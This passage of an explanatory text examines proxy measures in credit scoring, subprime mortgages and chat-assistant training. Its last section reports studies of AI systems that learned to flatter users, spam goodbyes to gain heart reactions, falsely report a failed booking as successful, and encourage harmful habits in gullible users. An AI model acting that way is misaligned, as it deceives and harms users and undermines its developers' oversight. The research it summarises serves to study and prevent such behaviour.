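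Random approvals provide the missing facts directly, but they are expensive. At the rates above, Monedo's 1,967 random loans included about 530 more bad ones than the same number of normal approvals would have. A lender can reduce the cost by approving only a small share of applicants at random or offering them smaller loans, although small loans may not show how people would repay large ones.

### Default is not the same as loss

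Even a perfect prediction of default doesn't show which loans will make money. Suppose a default costs the lender 45% of the loan on average. Loan A pays 7% interest and has a 5% risk of default, while Loan B pays 18% and has a 15% risk. The expected returns are

**Loan A: 0.95 × 7% − 0.05 × 45% = 4.4%**

**Loan B: 0.85 × 18% − 0.15 × 45% ≈ 8.6%**

A lender that minimises defaults will choose Loan A, although Loan B is expected to earn almost twice as much. *Profit scoring* trains a model to predict the return on a loan instead of the chance of default.

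Vateha (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, compared predicting default with predicting annual return on 1.2 million loans from Lending Club, an American website that matched borrowers with investors. About 19.5% of the loans defaulted, but roughly 11% of those defaults still made money, typically because the borrower had stopped paying near the end. Vateha trained five models to predict default and five similar ones to predict return. On the test set, the default models earned an average total profit of $9.8 million, and the return models earned $12.9 million.

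Most of the difference came from approving more loans. The profit models approved 67–73% of the loans and the default models 58–67%, while the average return on an approved loan was only slightly higher for the profit models. The default models may therefore have used too strict a cutoff. If so, a lender could have gained part of the extra profit by relaxing it. The profit models' returns also varied more from loan to loan. The data included only loans that had passed Lending Club's own checks, so the results don't cover applicants the company had rejected.

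Profit also has to be defined. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) describes a disagreement over which rate of return to use, and notes that the annualised rate gives more weight to profits that arrive sooner. In the first example, an annualised rate could make the loan repaid in month 3 look as good as the one that ran for three years, although the shorter loan brought in $367 and the longer one $2,480. Rating them equally is reasonable if the lender can immediately lend the money again at the same rate, but not if new borrowers are hard to find.

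A short-term measure can also lead a lender to turn down profitable customers. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British company that made high-cost loans and evaluated its loan examiners by a short-run outcome instead of long-run profit. Applications reached the examiners more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how profitable the borderline applicants were. Judged by long-run profit, the examiners were biased against immigrants and older people. Borderline applicants from these groups were more profitable than other borderline applicants, so the company should have approved more of them. The short-run measure showed no sign of this bias.

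Dobbie and colleagues explain this with a model in which the short-run measure makes examiners too hard on people who are short of cash, who might miss an early payment and still turn out to be profitable customers. In the 2018 version of the paper, they concluded that basing loan decisions on machine learning predictions of long-run profit could both raise profits and remove the bias. A better proxy would have helped the lender as well as the applicants it was wrongly rejecting.

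### The lender's profit and the borrower's interests

A loan can also be profitable for the lender and bad for the borrower. In the first example, the borrower who stopped paying in month 30 had already paid back slightly more than the amount borrowed. But the borrower still owes about $2,300 and has a default on record, which will make it harder to borrow again.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how lending rules affect borrowers' credit scores. In their model, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it by more. Their illustration uses a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150. If the chance of repayment is *p*, the expected change is

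**75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150**

which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. The lender's cutoff depends on its own gains and losses. Suppose an ordinary loan earns the lender $1 if the borrower repays and loses $4 if not, so it makes money only if *p* is above 80%. A high-interest loan earns $3 and loses $4, so its cutoff is about 57%.

| Chance of repayment | Expected change in credit score | Expected profit, ordinary loan | Expected profit, high-interest loan |
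|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +$0.50 | +$2.30 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −$0.25 | +$1.25 |
| 60% | −15 | −$1.00 | +$0.20 |

Both lenders are maximising profit correctly, but the ordinary lender is too cautious from the borrowers' point of view. It rejects people with a 75% chance of repayment, whose credit scores would rise on average if they received a loan. The high-interest lender approves people with a 60% chance of repayment, whose scores will fall on average.

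Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in rules meant to make lending fairer, such as approving the same share of applicants from two groups. These rules often lower the cutoff for the disadvantaged group. If the ordinary lender lowers it from 80% to 70%, the additional borrowers will gain on average, but if the lender lowers it to 50%, many of them will lose and the whole group's average score may fall. The researchers proved that common fairness rules can harm the group they are meant to help, even in cases where maximising profit would not.

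Their model covers one round of lending. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) simulated many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static*. They tested a rule that required equal approval rates across groups for people who would repay. The disadvantaged group received more loans than under a rule that maximised profit, but the gap in credit scores between the groups widened. The simulation can't show whether that group was better off, because that depends on how much a loan is worth compared with a good score.

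Both studies also take each borrower's chance of repayment as given, although the lender can change it by offering a larger loan or charging more interest. In *The Causal Learning of Retail Delinquency*, Huang, Leung and colleagues (2020) note that online lenders have seen their credit decisions affect repayment. Ordinary records can hide this effect because lenders usually give higher limits to people with higher incomes, who are less likely to default anyway. A model trained on those records may associate high limits with good repayment, and a lender could wrongly conclude that raising someone's limit is safe. Huang and colleagues developed a way to estimate how the same person would repay with a different limit. They tested it on partly simulated data from a large technology company, so its accuracy for real changes in lending remains uncertain.

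Repayment is itself a proxy for the borrower's welfare. A loan for car repairs may help someone keep a job, while borrowing to pay off another loan may only postpone a crisis, but a credit score doesn't record what the money was for. In Liu and colleagues' model, a borrower who skips meals to repay gains the same 75 points as one who repays comfortably.

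## Subprime mortgages: lending to the credit score

A lender that keeps its loans loses money when it misjudges a borrower. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, many American mortgage lenders had much less to lose, because they sold their loans soon after making them. The buyers judged each loan by a few recorded figures, above all the borrower's credit score. Models based on those figures predicted the default rate fairly accurately while lenders kept most of their loans. As lenders sold more of their loans, the same models predicted far too few defaults.

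### What the buyers could see

In *securitisation*, a company combines thousands of loans into a pool and sells investors securities that pay out as the borrowers repay. The original lender gets its money back and can lend it again, and many investors share the risk. Subprime mortgages mostly went to people who had recently had trouble with debt. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006, according to *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009). A lender typically had to take a loan back only if the borrower defaulted within three months, so investors bore the losses from later defaults.

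*Hard information* is anything about a borrower that a lender can record and an outsider can check. The most important items were the FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio. The FICO score ranks people by their risk of a missed payment or worse in the next two years, using their credit history but not their income or savings. Someone who borrows $180,000 to buy a $200,000 house has a loan-to-value ratio of 90%.

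*Soft information* is what a loan officer learns but can't prove to anyone else. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives a borrower's job security and upcoming large expenses as examples. A loan officer might also suspect that an appraiser has overvalued the house. Soft information matters most when the hard information is inconclusive.

### Why lenders stopped asking

Rajan and colleagues argue that selling loans removes the reason to collect soft information. Their model is abstract, so here is an invented example. Suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for the same mortgage. Eighty have a 5% chance of defaulting, and the other 20, whose jobs are insecure, have a 40% chance. A loan earns $12,000 if the borrower repays and loses $60,000 if not, so the average loan earns $8,400 with a safe borrower and loses $16,800 with a risky one. A loan officer can find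 out which kind an applicant is through an interview that costs $500.

A lender that keeps its loans will interview everyone and reject the risky 20. This raises its profit from $336,000 to $622,000.

Suppose the lender sells every loan for what investors expect it to be worth. The investors can see the credit score, but they can't check whether an interview took place or what the loan officer concluded. If they trust the lender to reject risky applicants, they will pay $8,400 above the amount lent for each loan. The lender then makes the most money by skipping the interviews and selling 100 loans instead of 80. Investors who expect this will pay a premium of only $3,360 per loan, based on the average applicant. At that price, a careful lender would pay for the interviews, have fewer loans to sell and get nothing extra for their quality.

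| Lender's profit | Interviews everyone, lends to 80 | No interviews, lends to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the loans | $622,000 | $336,000 |
| Sells to investors who assume it interviews | $622,000 | $840,000 |
| Sells to investors who assume it doesn't | $218,800 | $336,000 |

So the lender stops interviewing, and the default rate among its borrowers rises from 5% to 12%, even though the applicants and their scores haven't changed. Once the market settles, investors know about the higher default rate and pay a fair price for the loans. But a model fitted to the older loans will still predict a default rate of 5%.

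Lenders that sell only some of their loans still have a stake in the rest. In the example, if the lender can't choose which loans it sells, it will keep interviewing if it sells less than about 57% of them and stop if it sells more than about 71%. Between those shares, the lender would do the opposite of whatever investors assumed about its interviewing, so neither assumption is stable. If the lender can choose, it will keep the loans it knows to be good and sell the others.

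An interview adds little if an applicant's score is excellent or the lender has full proof of income. If the argument is right, a model's errors should therefore be largest for applicants with low scores, small down payments and few documents.

### The loans of 1997 to 2006

Rajan and colleagues tested this on a database that covered more than 90% of securitised subprime loans by 2006. They used loans to people buying a first home, which grew in number from about 24,000 made in 1997 to about 615,000 made in 2006. They had no direct record of soft information, so they looked for signs that it was disappearing.

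One sign was that interest rates became more closely tied to borrowers' credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. If a loan officer's impressions matter, two people with the same score and ratio will often pay different rates. Those two figures explained only 3% of the variation in rates in 1997, but 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and almost 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among people with the same score, most quickly at scores below 600, where a loan officer's judgment should have mattered most.

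If lenders relied on credit scores because the scores had become more accurate, models based on the scores should have become more accurate too. If cheaper funding had led lenders to accept riskier borrowers at each score, they should have charged those borrowers more, and interest rates would have varied more.

The researchers then fitted a default model to loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans. The model used the score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and other recorded terms to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. The table shows how well it predicted defaults on later loans. The predicted rates are calculated from the actual rates and the reported errors.

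| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

The average credit score rose from 603 in 2000 to 639 in 2004, so lending appeared to be getting safer in the recorded data. This helps to explain why the model predicted fewer defaults. Its errors were larger for borrowers with lower scores and higher loan-to-value ratios, as the argument implies.

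The models' errors also varied with documentation. The researchers fitted separate models for borrowers with and without full documentation of their income and assets, and refitted both each year with the latest loans. For loans made in 2006, the models underestimated the default rate by 9.8 percentage points for borrowers with full documentation and by 20.1 points for the rest. The two groups mostly lived in the same areas, so local job losses or house prices are unlikely to account for the whole gap. As a check, the researchers used loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict the default rate among poorly documented loans made in 1999, and the prediction was off by less than one point.

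All these figures come from the January 2009 draft. The abstract of the published article, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), gives no figures but reports the same pattern in the same years. It places less emphasis on lenders failing to collect soft information and more on their ignoring information that investors would not see. It adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation grew, which may partly explain why the model failed. In the early years, a loan officer with doubts about a borrower would have charged a higher rate, so the rate brought some soft information into the model. Later, the rate added little information beyond the credit score.

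The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on a trend over time. The researchers knew that the market as a whole was selling more each year, but not how much each lender sold. Much else also changed in those years.

### The cutoff at 620

Comparing similar loans made at the same time would avoid that problem, and a common rule of thumb seemed to make this possible. Many in the industry treated a credit score of 620 as the minimum for an acceptable loan. A poorly documented loan to someone with a score of 621 was easier to sell than one to someone with 619, although the two scores indicate almost the same risk. Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig found that securitised loans just above the cutoff defaulted roughly 10–25% more often than those just below it. They concluded that lenders were less careful with loans they expected to sell.

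The economists Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed this. They argued that lenders had taken the cutoff from the guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, and used it to decide how closely to check an applicant, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. If so, defaults would jump at 620 even if selling loans did not affect how carefully lenders examined applicants. They found that data on individual loans fitted their account better.

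Both accounts imply that lenders asked fewer questions once a score passed the cutoff. They differ on whether securitisation was the reason, so the jump at 620 is better evidence that lenders relied on the score than that they did so because they were selling the loans.

### Falling house prices

Falling house prices are a simpler explanation for the wave of defaults. When prices rise, a borrower who can't keep up the payments can sell the house and repay the loan, or borrow more against it. When prices fall, the house may be worth less than the debt.

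Rajan and colleagues tried to account for this by adding the change in house prices over the two years after each loan to their model, which nobody could have known when the loan was made. They used state averages and refitted the model every year:

| Error in the predicted default rate (percentage points) | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
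| Refitted with all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices included | 4.9 | 6.1 |

About half of the refitted model's error therefore remained after controlling for house prices, 59% for 2005 and 40% for 2006. The control made little difference for loans made between 2001 and 2004, when prices were still rising, so falling prices can't explain why the model was already underestimating defaults in those years.

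*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, by Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, puts much more weight on house prices. They found that loans made in 2005 and 2006 were somewhat riskier than earlier ones, but not nearly enough to explain the crisis. The average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans from 2004. When they fitted models to data available at the end of 2004 and supplied actual house prices after that date, the models predicted a large rise in foreclosures starting in 2007.

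Analysts at the time also seem to have understood how falling house prices would affect subprime loans. In 2005, a large investment bank estimated that a typical pool of these loans would lose 17% if house prices fell by 5%. Market prices later implied a loss of 18.3%. But the bank had given this "meltdown" scenario only a 5% chance. This suggests that analysts mainly misjudged how likely house prices were to fall, rather than how borrowers would react if they did.

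Gerardi and colleagues consider their results inconsistent with the view that securitisation drove the crisis, but acknowledge that their own models often predicted too few defaults. Lending standards may have slipped in ways the data didn't record, or the models may have underestimated how sharply defaults rise when prices fall. They knew of no research that could distinguish between these explanations. The same doubt applies to the half of the error that Rajan and colleagues attribute to lenders. The Rajan model's estimate of the effect of house prices came mostly from years of rising prices, and the model used state averages, which miss neighbourhoods where prices collapsed.

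A third explanation, that monthly payments jumped when low introductory interest rates ended, had less support. Gerardi and colleagues cite work by Mayer, Pence and Sherlund and by others showing that most borrowers who defaulted on such loans did so long before the first increase.

Gerardi and colleagues also found a flaw in the labels. A borrower might refinance twice and then default on the third loan. Data on individual loans would show two successes and one failure, though the household had been in growing trouble throughout. Data that followed each homeowner from purchase to sale or foreclosure would show only one failure, and they gave a better estimate of how sensitive defaults were to house prices. Lenders could have obtained such data for Massachusetts, but apparently few used them.

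Both explanations are probably partly right. Changes in lending fit the moderate errors of 2001 to 2004 and the gap between well and poorly documented loans, while falling house prices explain much of the very large errors that followed. The two may also have made each other worse, since a borrower with an insecure job and no savings has few other ways to repay the loan when the house loses value.

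### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data can break down when a policy changes, because the pattern depends on how people behaved under the old policy. To predict the effect of a new policy, a model therefore has to include how people will respond to it.

Rajan and colleagues treat the market's decision to price loans by hard information as the "policy." They point out that more data wouldn't have helped, because a longer history would only have added loans from the years when lenders were careful. Refitting the model each year reduced the errors, but each refit used loans made under the previous year's lending habits. The labels also arrived late, as they do for any loan.

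The companies that rated mortgage securities were slow to adjust. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its default predictions for loans without documentation by about 60%. Rajan and colleagues found that, for securities backed by loans from 2005 and 2006, the size of the top-rated securities' cushion against losses was almost unrelated to how badly a simple model underestimated defaults. They also warn that bank capital requirements based on default models are vulnerable to the same problem.

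Securitisation can't be the only reason such models fail. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) studied mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. Both the traditional statistical model and machine learning methods quickly became inaccurate on loans from other years. This included years after 2008, when private mortgage securitisation had almost disappeared, although lenders still passed on some of the risk by selling many loans through government-backed programmes. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how a borrower's recorded characteristics relate to later events that trigger default, such as a fall in house prices. Training on a mixture of good and bad years made the traditional model more stable but did little for the machine learning method they tested, a random forest.

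### Borrowers who adapt to a score

In the subprime case, mainly the lenders adapted. Rajan and colleagues also considered whether borrowers had inflated their scores before applying. If so, the scores should have dropped soon after the loan. But such drops were more common among people with high scores, while the model's errors were concentrated among people with low scores.

Newer kinds of score are easier for borrowers to influence. In Kenya, lending apps use machine learning to judge applicants by how they use their phones, and at one point 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out which behaviour a lender's algorithm rewarded, then took $30,000 in a day. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes this case and a field experiment on how ordinary people respond to such scores.

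The researchers gave 1,557 people in and around Nairobi an app that recorded their phone use. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they offered weekly cash rewards. At first they paid for single actions chosen at random, such as sending texts, to see how easily people could change each one. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports that each additional cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each additional cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Incoming messages were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complex patterns, such as how much call lengths varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

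These measurements let the researchers design a score that allows for people's reactions. Suppose a rule pays β shillings per text, and the total effort of sending *n* extra texts is worth ½cn² shillings to a person. The person will keep going until the effort of one more text, cn, equals the payment, so they send

**n = β / c**

extra texts. If *c* were the same for everyone, everyone would send the same number of extra texts and the order wouldn't change. The trouble is that some people find it much easier than others. Imagine that people with higher incomes naturally send more texts:

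| | Texts with no reward | Texts at 1 shilling each | Texts at 3 shillings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, higher income (c = 1) | 50 | 51 | 53 |
| Person B, lower income (c = 0.05) | 20 | 40 | 80 |

With a reward of 3 shillings, the rule will mistake Person B for the richer of the two. With a reward of 1 shilling, it still gets the order right. An ordinary model chooses the weight β that best fits the unrewarded behaviour *x*. The researchers' method chooses the weight that will fit best after people have reacted, by minimising the average of

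**[y − α − β(x + β/c)]²**

where *y* is the true outcome and α is a constant. This tends to shift weight from actions that are easy to fake to ones that are harder.

In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. It told some participants only this and showed others the formula as well. The 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* illustrates the formula with a rule that deducts one shilling for every ten texts and adds five for every ten calls. Revealing the formula reduced the performance of the ordinary rules by 23%, but reduced the performance of the adjusted rules by only 9.3%.

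The experiment shows that people respond to a score and that a designer can partly plan for that response. It provides less evidence of how much a real lender would lose, because phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income even before anyone had a reason to change it, and the rewards lasted a week at a time. The adjusted rules also required months of paid experiments to find out what people could easily fake.

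Companies more often keep the formula secret and retrain the model as behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which retraining fails. The first model gives a large weight to an action that is informative but easy to fake, so people fake it. This makes the action uninformative, so the next model gives it no weight and people stop faking it. The action then becomes informative again, and the third model is almost the same as the first. Each model fits its training data well but does badly as soon as people react to it.

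People can try to raise a credit score without gaming it. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named qualifying for larger loans as one of their five main reasons for keeping savings in mobile accounts. A borrower who saves more to raise their score may really be more likely to repay, unlike one who sends 25 extra texts.

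## Chat assistants: instant ratings and the user's longer interest

People score a chat assistant's answers, and training changes the model to raise those scores. The developer wants answers that serve people well, but people give most ratings within moments of reading an answer. A tenant who asks whether to withhold rent may like a confident "yes", then learn two months later that withholding it was grounds for eviction.

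### How ratings become a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so developers tune it further. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices:

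**Pr(a rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))**

If answers A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a rater will prefer A. If raters prefer A 80% of the time, A's score should be about 1.4 higher than B's. The assistant then writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

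The score predicts which answer a rater would choose, and the rater is guessing whether the answer will help. Raters can judge clarity and tone immediately, but they often can't tell whether a claim is true or advice will work.

Developers now train chat assistants on more than human feedback. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that the training material often includes examples generated from a written statement of how the assistant should behave. They add that human feedback still plays a central role, and that most preference datasets record only short-term preferences.

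### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The update changed the model's use of feedback, its memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight, so a new reward can weaken the influence of the others.

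An invented example shows how a small increase in the weight given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a flattering reply score higher than a candid one. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan. The main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68.

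Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. None of the tests required for release measured flattery either. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it launched the update.

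OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The thumbs ratings could hardly have revealed the problem, since the model had just learned to raise them. By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

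OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain than its account of the events. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, stated that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, a second account gave a more cautious "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the flattery. The company believed these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would directly test whether that reward contributed to the flattery.

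The speed of the discovery also suggests that a longer A/B test might not have helped much. The testers noticed something before the launch, so OpenAI probably needed a different measure more than extra time.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and release some updates to volunteers first. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. In its earlier account, OpenAI had promised to change how it used feedback, so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain in either account how it would measure that.

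### Training on heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Meta of three versions of an assistant. They differed only in how much weight their training gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to a reply. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one, then combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

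| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training increased hearts, though the smaller increase is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%). But people often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the assistant learned to say goodbye. The heavily weighted version sometimes did so repeatedly while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

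The helpfulness scores are also a proxy, because they come from a reward model trained on the choices of paid annotators. Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the heavily weighted version came back less often. They mention that their heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals.

### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

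People who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess. Suppose a television has a 10% chance of having the resolution a customer needs. The right television is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant says the chance is 10%, the customer expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from buying the television and doesn't buy it. If the assistant says the chance is 90%, the customer expects 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, buys it, and on average ends up with −0.8. A customer who gives a rating before the television arrives will prefer the assistant that said 90%.

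Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating after an outcome. Real outcomes take time and can harm people, so the method uses a language model to simulate what happens next and shows the result to the rater. The simulation doesn't need to be very accurate, as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. If it wrongly put the television's chance at 20%, the false claim would still score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 for an honest answer.

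Researchers trained one assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Language models played the customers and raters during training, but 200 people then tried the finished assistants. Each participant had a requirement, such as a certain resolution, and had to ask the assistant about products whose features were hidden. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers used the returns to calculate a regret rate.

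| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings are so close that chance could easily explain the difference. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant to the one that had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The participants chose from fixed questions and weren't spending their own money, so the exact figures probably wouldn't hold in a real shop. Shopping is also an easy case to simulate, since one fact settles whether the advice was good. The effects of advice about a marriage would be harder to simulate.

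A model trained on user ratings can also learn to single out the few users who reward bad behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the users were gullible and liked having their harmful habits encouraged. It learned to recognise these users and encourage their habits, while still giving the others sensible advice.

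The developer would learn very little about those 2% from an average rating, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often found nothing unusual either. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward manipulative replies, so the study shows how a model may respond if such users exist, but not how common they are.

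### Flattery and personal conflicts

An assistant's excessive praise or agreement is called *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models, all released by 2025. On average, the models approved of what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that every one of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

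In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own life with an assistant for eight rounds. For half of them, the assistant approved of their behaviour, and for the others it disapproved. People with the approving assistant rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. Approval reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% in one and 21% in the other.

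These experiments compare praise with blame. The researchers instructed the disapproving assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same paper). Some of the difference may therefore come from scolding, which could have made people more willing to apologise. The researchers did not include a neutral assistant, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

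Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral assistant, which presented several points of view without taking sides. Among the 1,099 participants in that comparison, those who had one conversation about a conflict with a flattering assistant were no more likely to blame the other person, and no less able to see the other side, than those who talked to the neutral one. The two teams measured different things, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but one flattering conversation probably does less harm than the earlier comparison with a scolding assistant suggests.

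There is stronger evidence that users prefer flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant without telling them which was which. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. These participants tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to mention objective advice. A high rating may therefore reflect how pleasant a conversation was, even if the developer wanted to know whether the advice was good.

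### Weeks and months of use

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Participants in three of the groups discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant. Throughout the experiment, people with the flattering assistant found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one. They also felt increasingly understood.

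However, they were less satisfied with their social life outside the experiment, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The effect is small. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the flattered group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think being understood so easily by an assistant makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison, and a statistical analysis of the participants' answers was consistent with this.

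A longer A/B test of helpfulness ratings would not have revealed the problem, because people never came to rate the flattering assistant less favorably. The harm appeared in a different part of their lives, and the researchers found it only because they asked about it.

Longer studies have more trouble establishing causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and users chose how much to talk to the characters. Someone whose friends have moved away may become unhappy and turn to a chatbot for company, even if the chatbot does no harm.

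People's feelings about an assistant also change as they become familiar with it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask for relationship advice on five consecutive days, from assistants that either knew personal details about them or didn't. Changes in how close people felt to the assistant, and how useful they found it, came more from repeated use than from the personal details. Without a control group, a company that introduced personalisation could easily mistake the effect of repeated use on its ratings for an effect of the new feature.

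Some chatbots seem to have lasting benefits. In a randomised trial of a well-being app, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that users had more positive feelings than the control group after four weeks (by 0.23 standard deviations) and six weeks (0.33). *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. After a month, users' distress scores had fallen by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the control group, although only 173 people answered that survey. Each chatbot had a specific intended outcome, which the researchers measured directly.

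### Usage as a measure

Developers can also judge an assistant by how much people use it, which requires no ratings. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early example at the chatbot company Chai. Its reward model learned from 50 million partial conversations, with records of how many more messages each user sent, whether they asked for a different reply, and any star ratings. For each message, the chatbot wrote several replies and sent the one with the highest predicted reward. The researchers judged the system by user retention.

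Time spent with a chatbot is as ambiguous a measure as time spent on a social feed. Participants in the well-being trial used the app on 3.5 days a week, though only two were required, and they apparently benefited. But *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations also tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. A developer who looked only at usage could mistake these users' continued conversations for satisfaction.

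### What ratings can tell a developer

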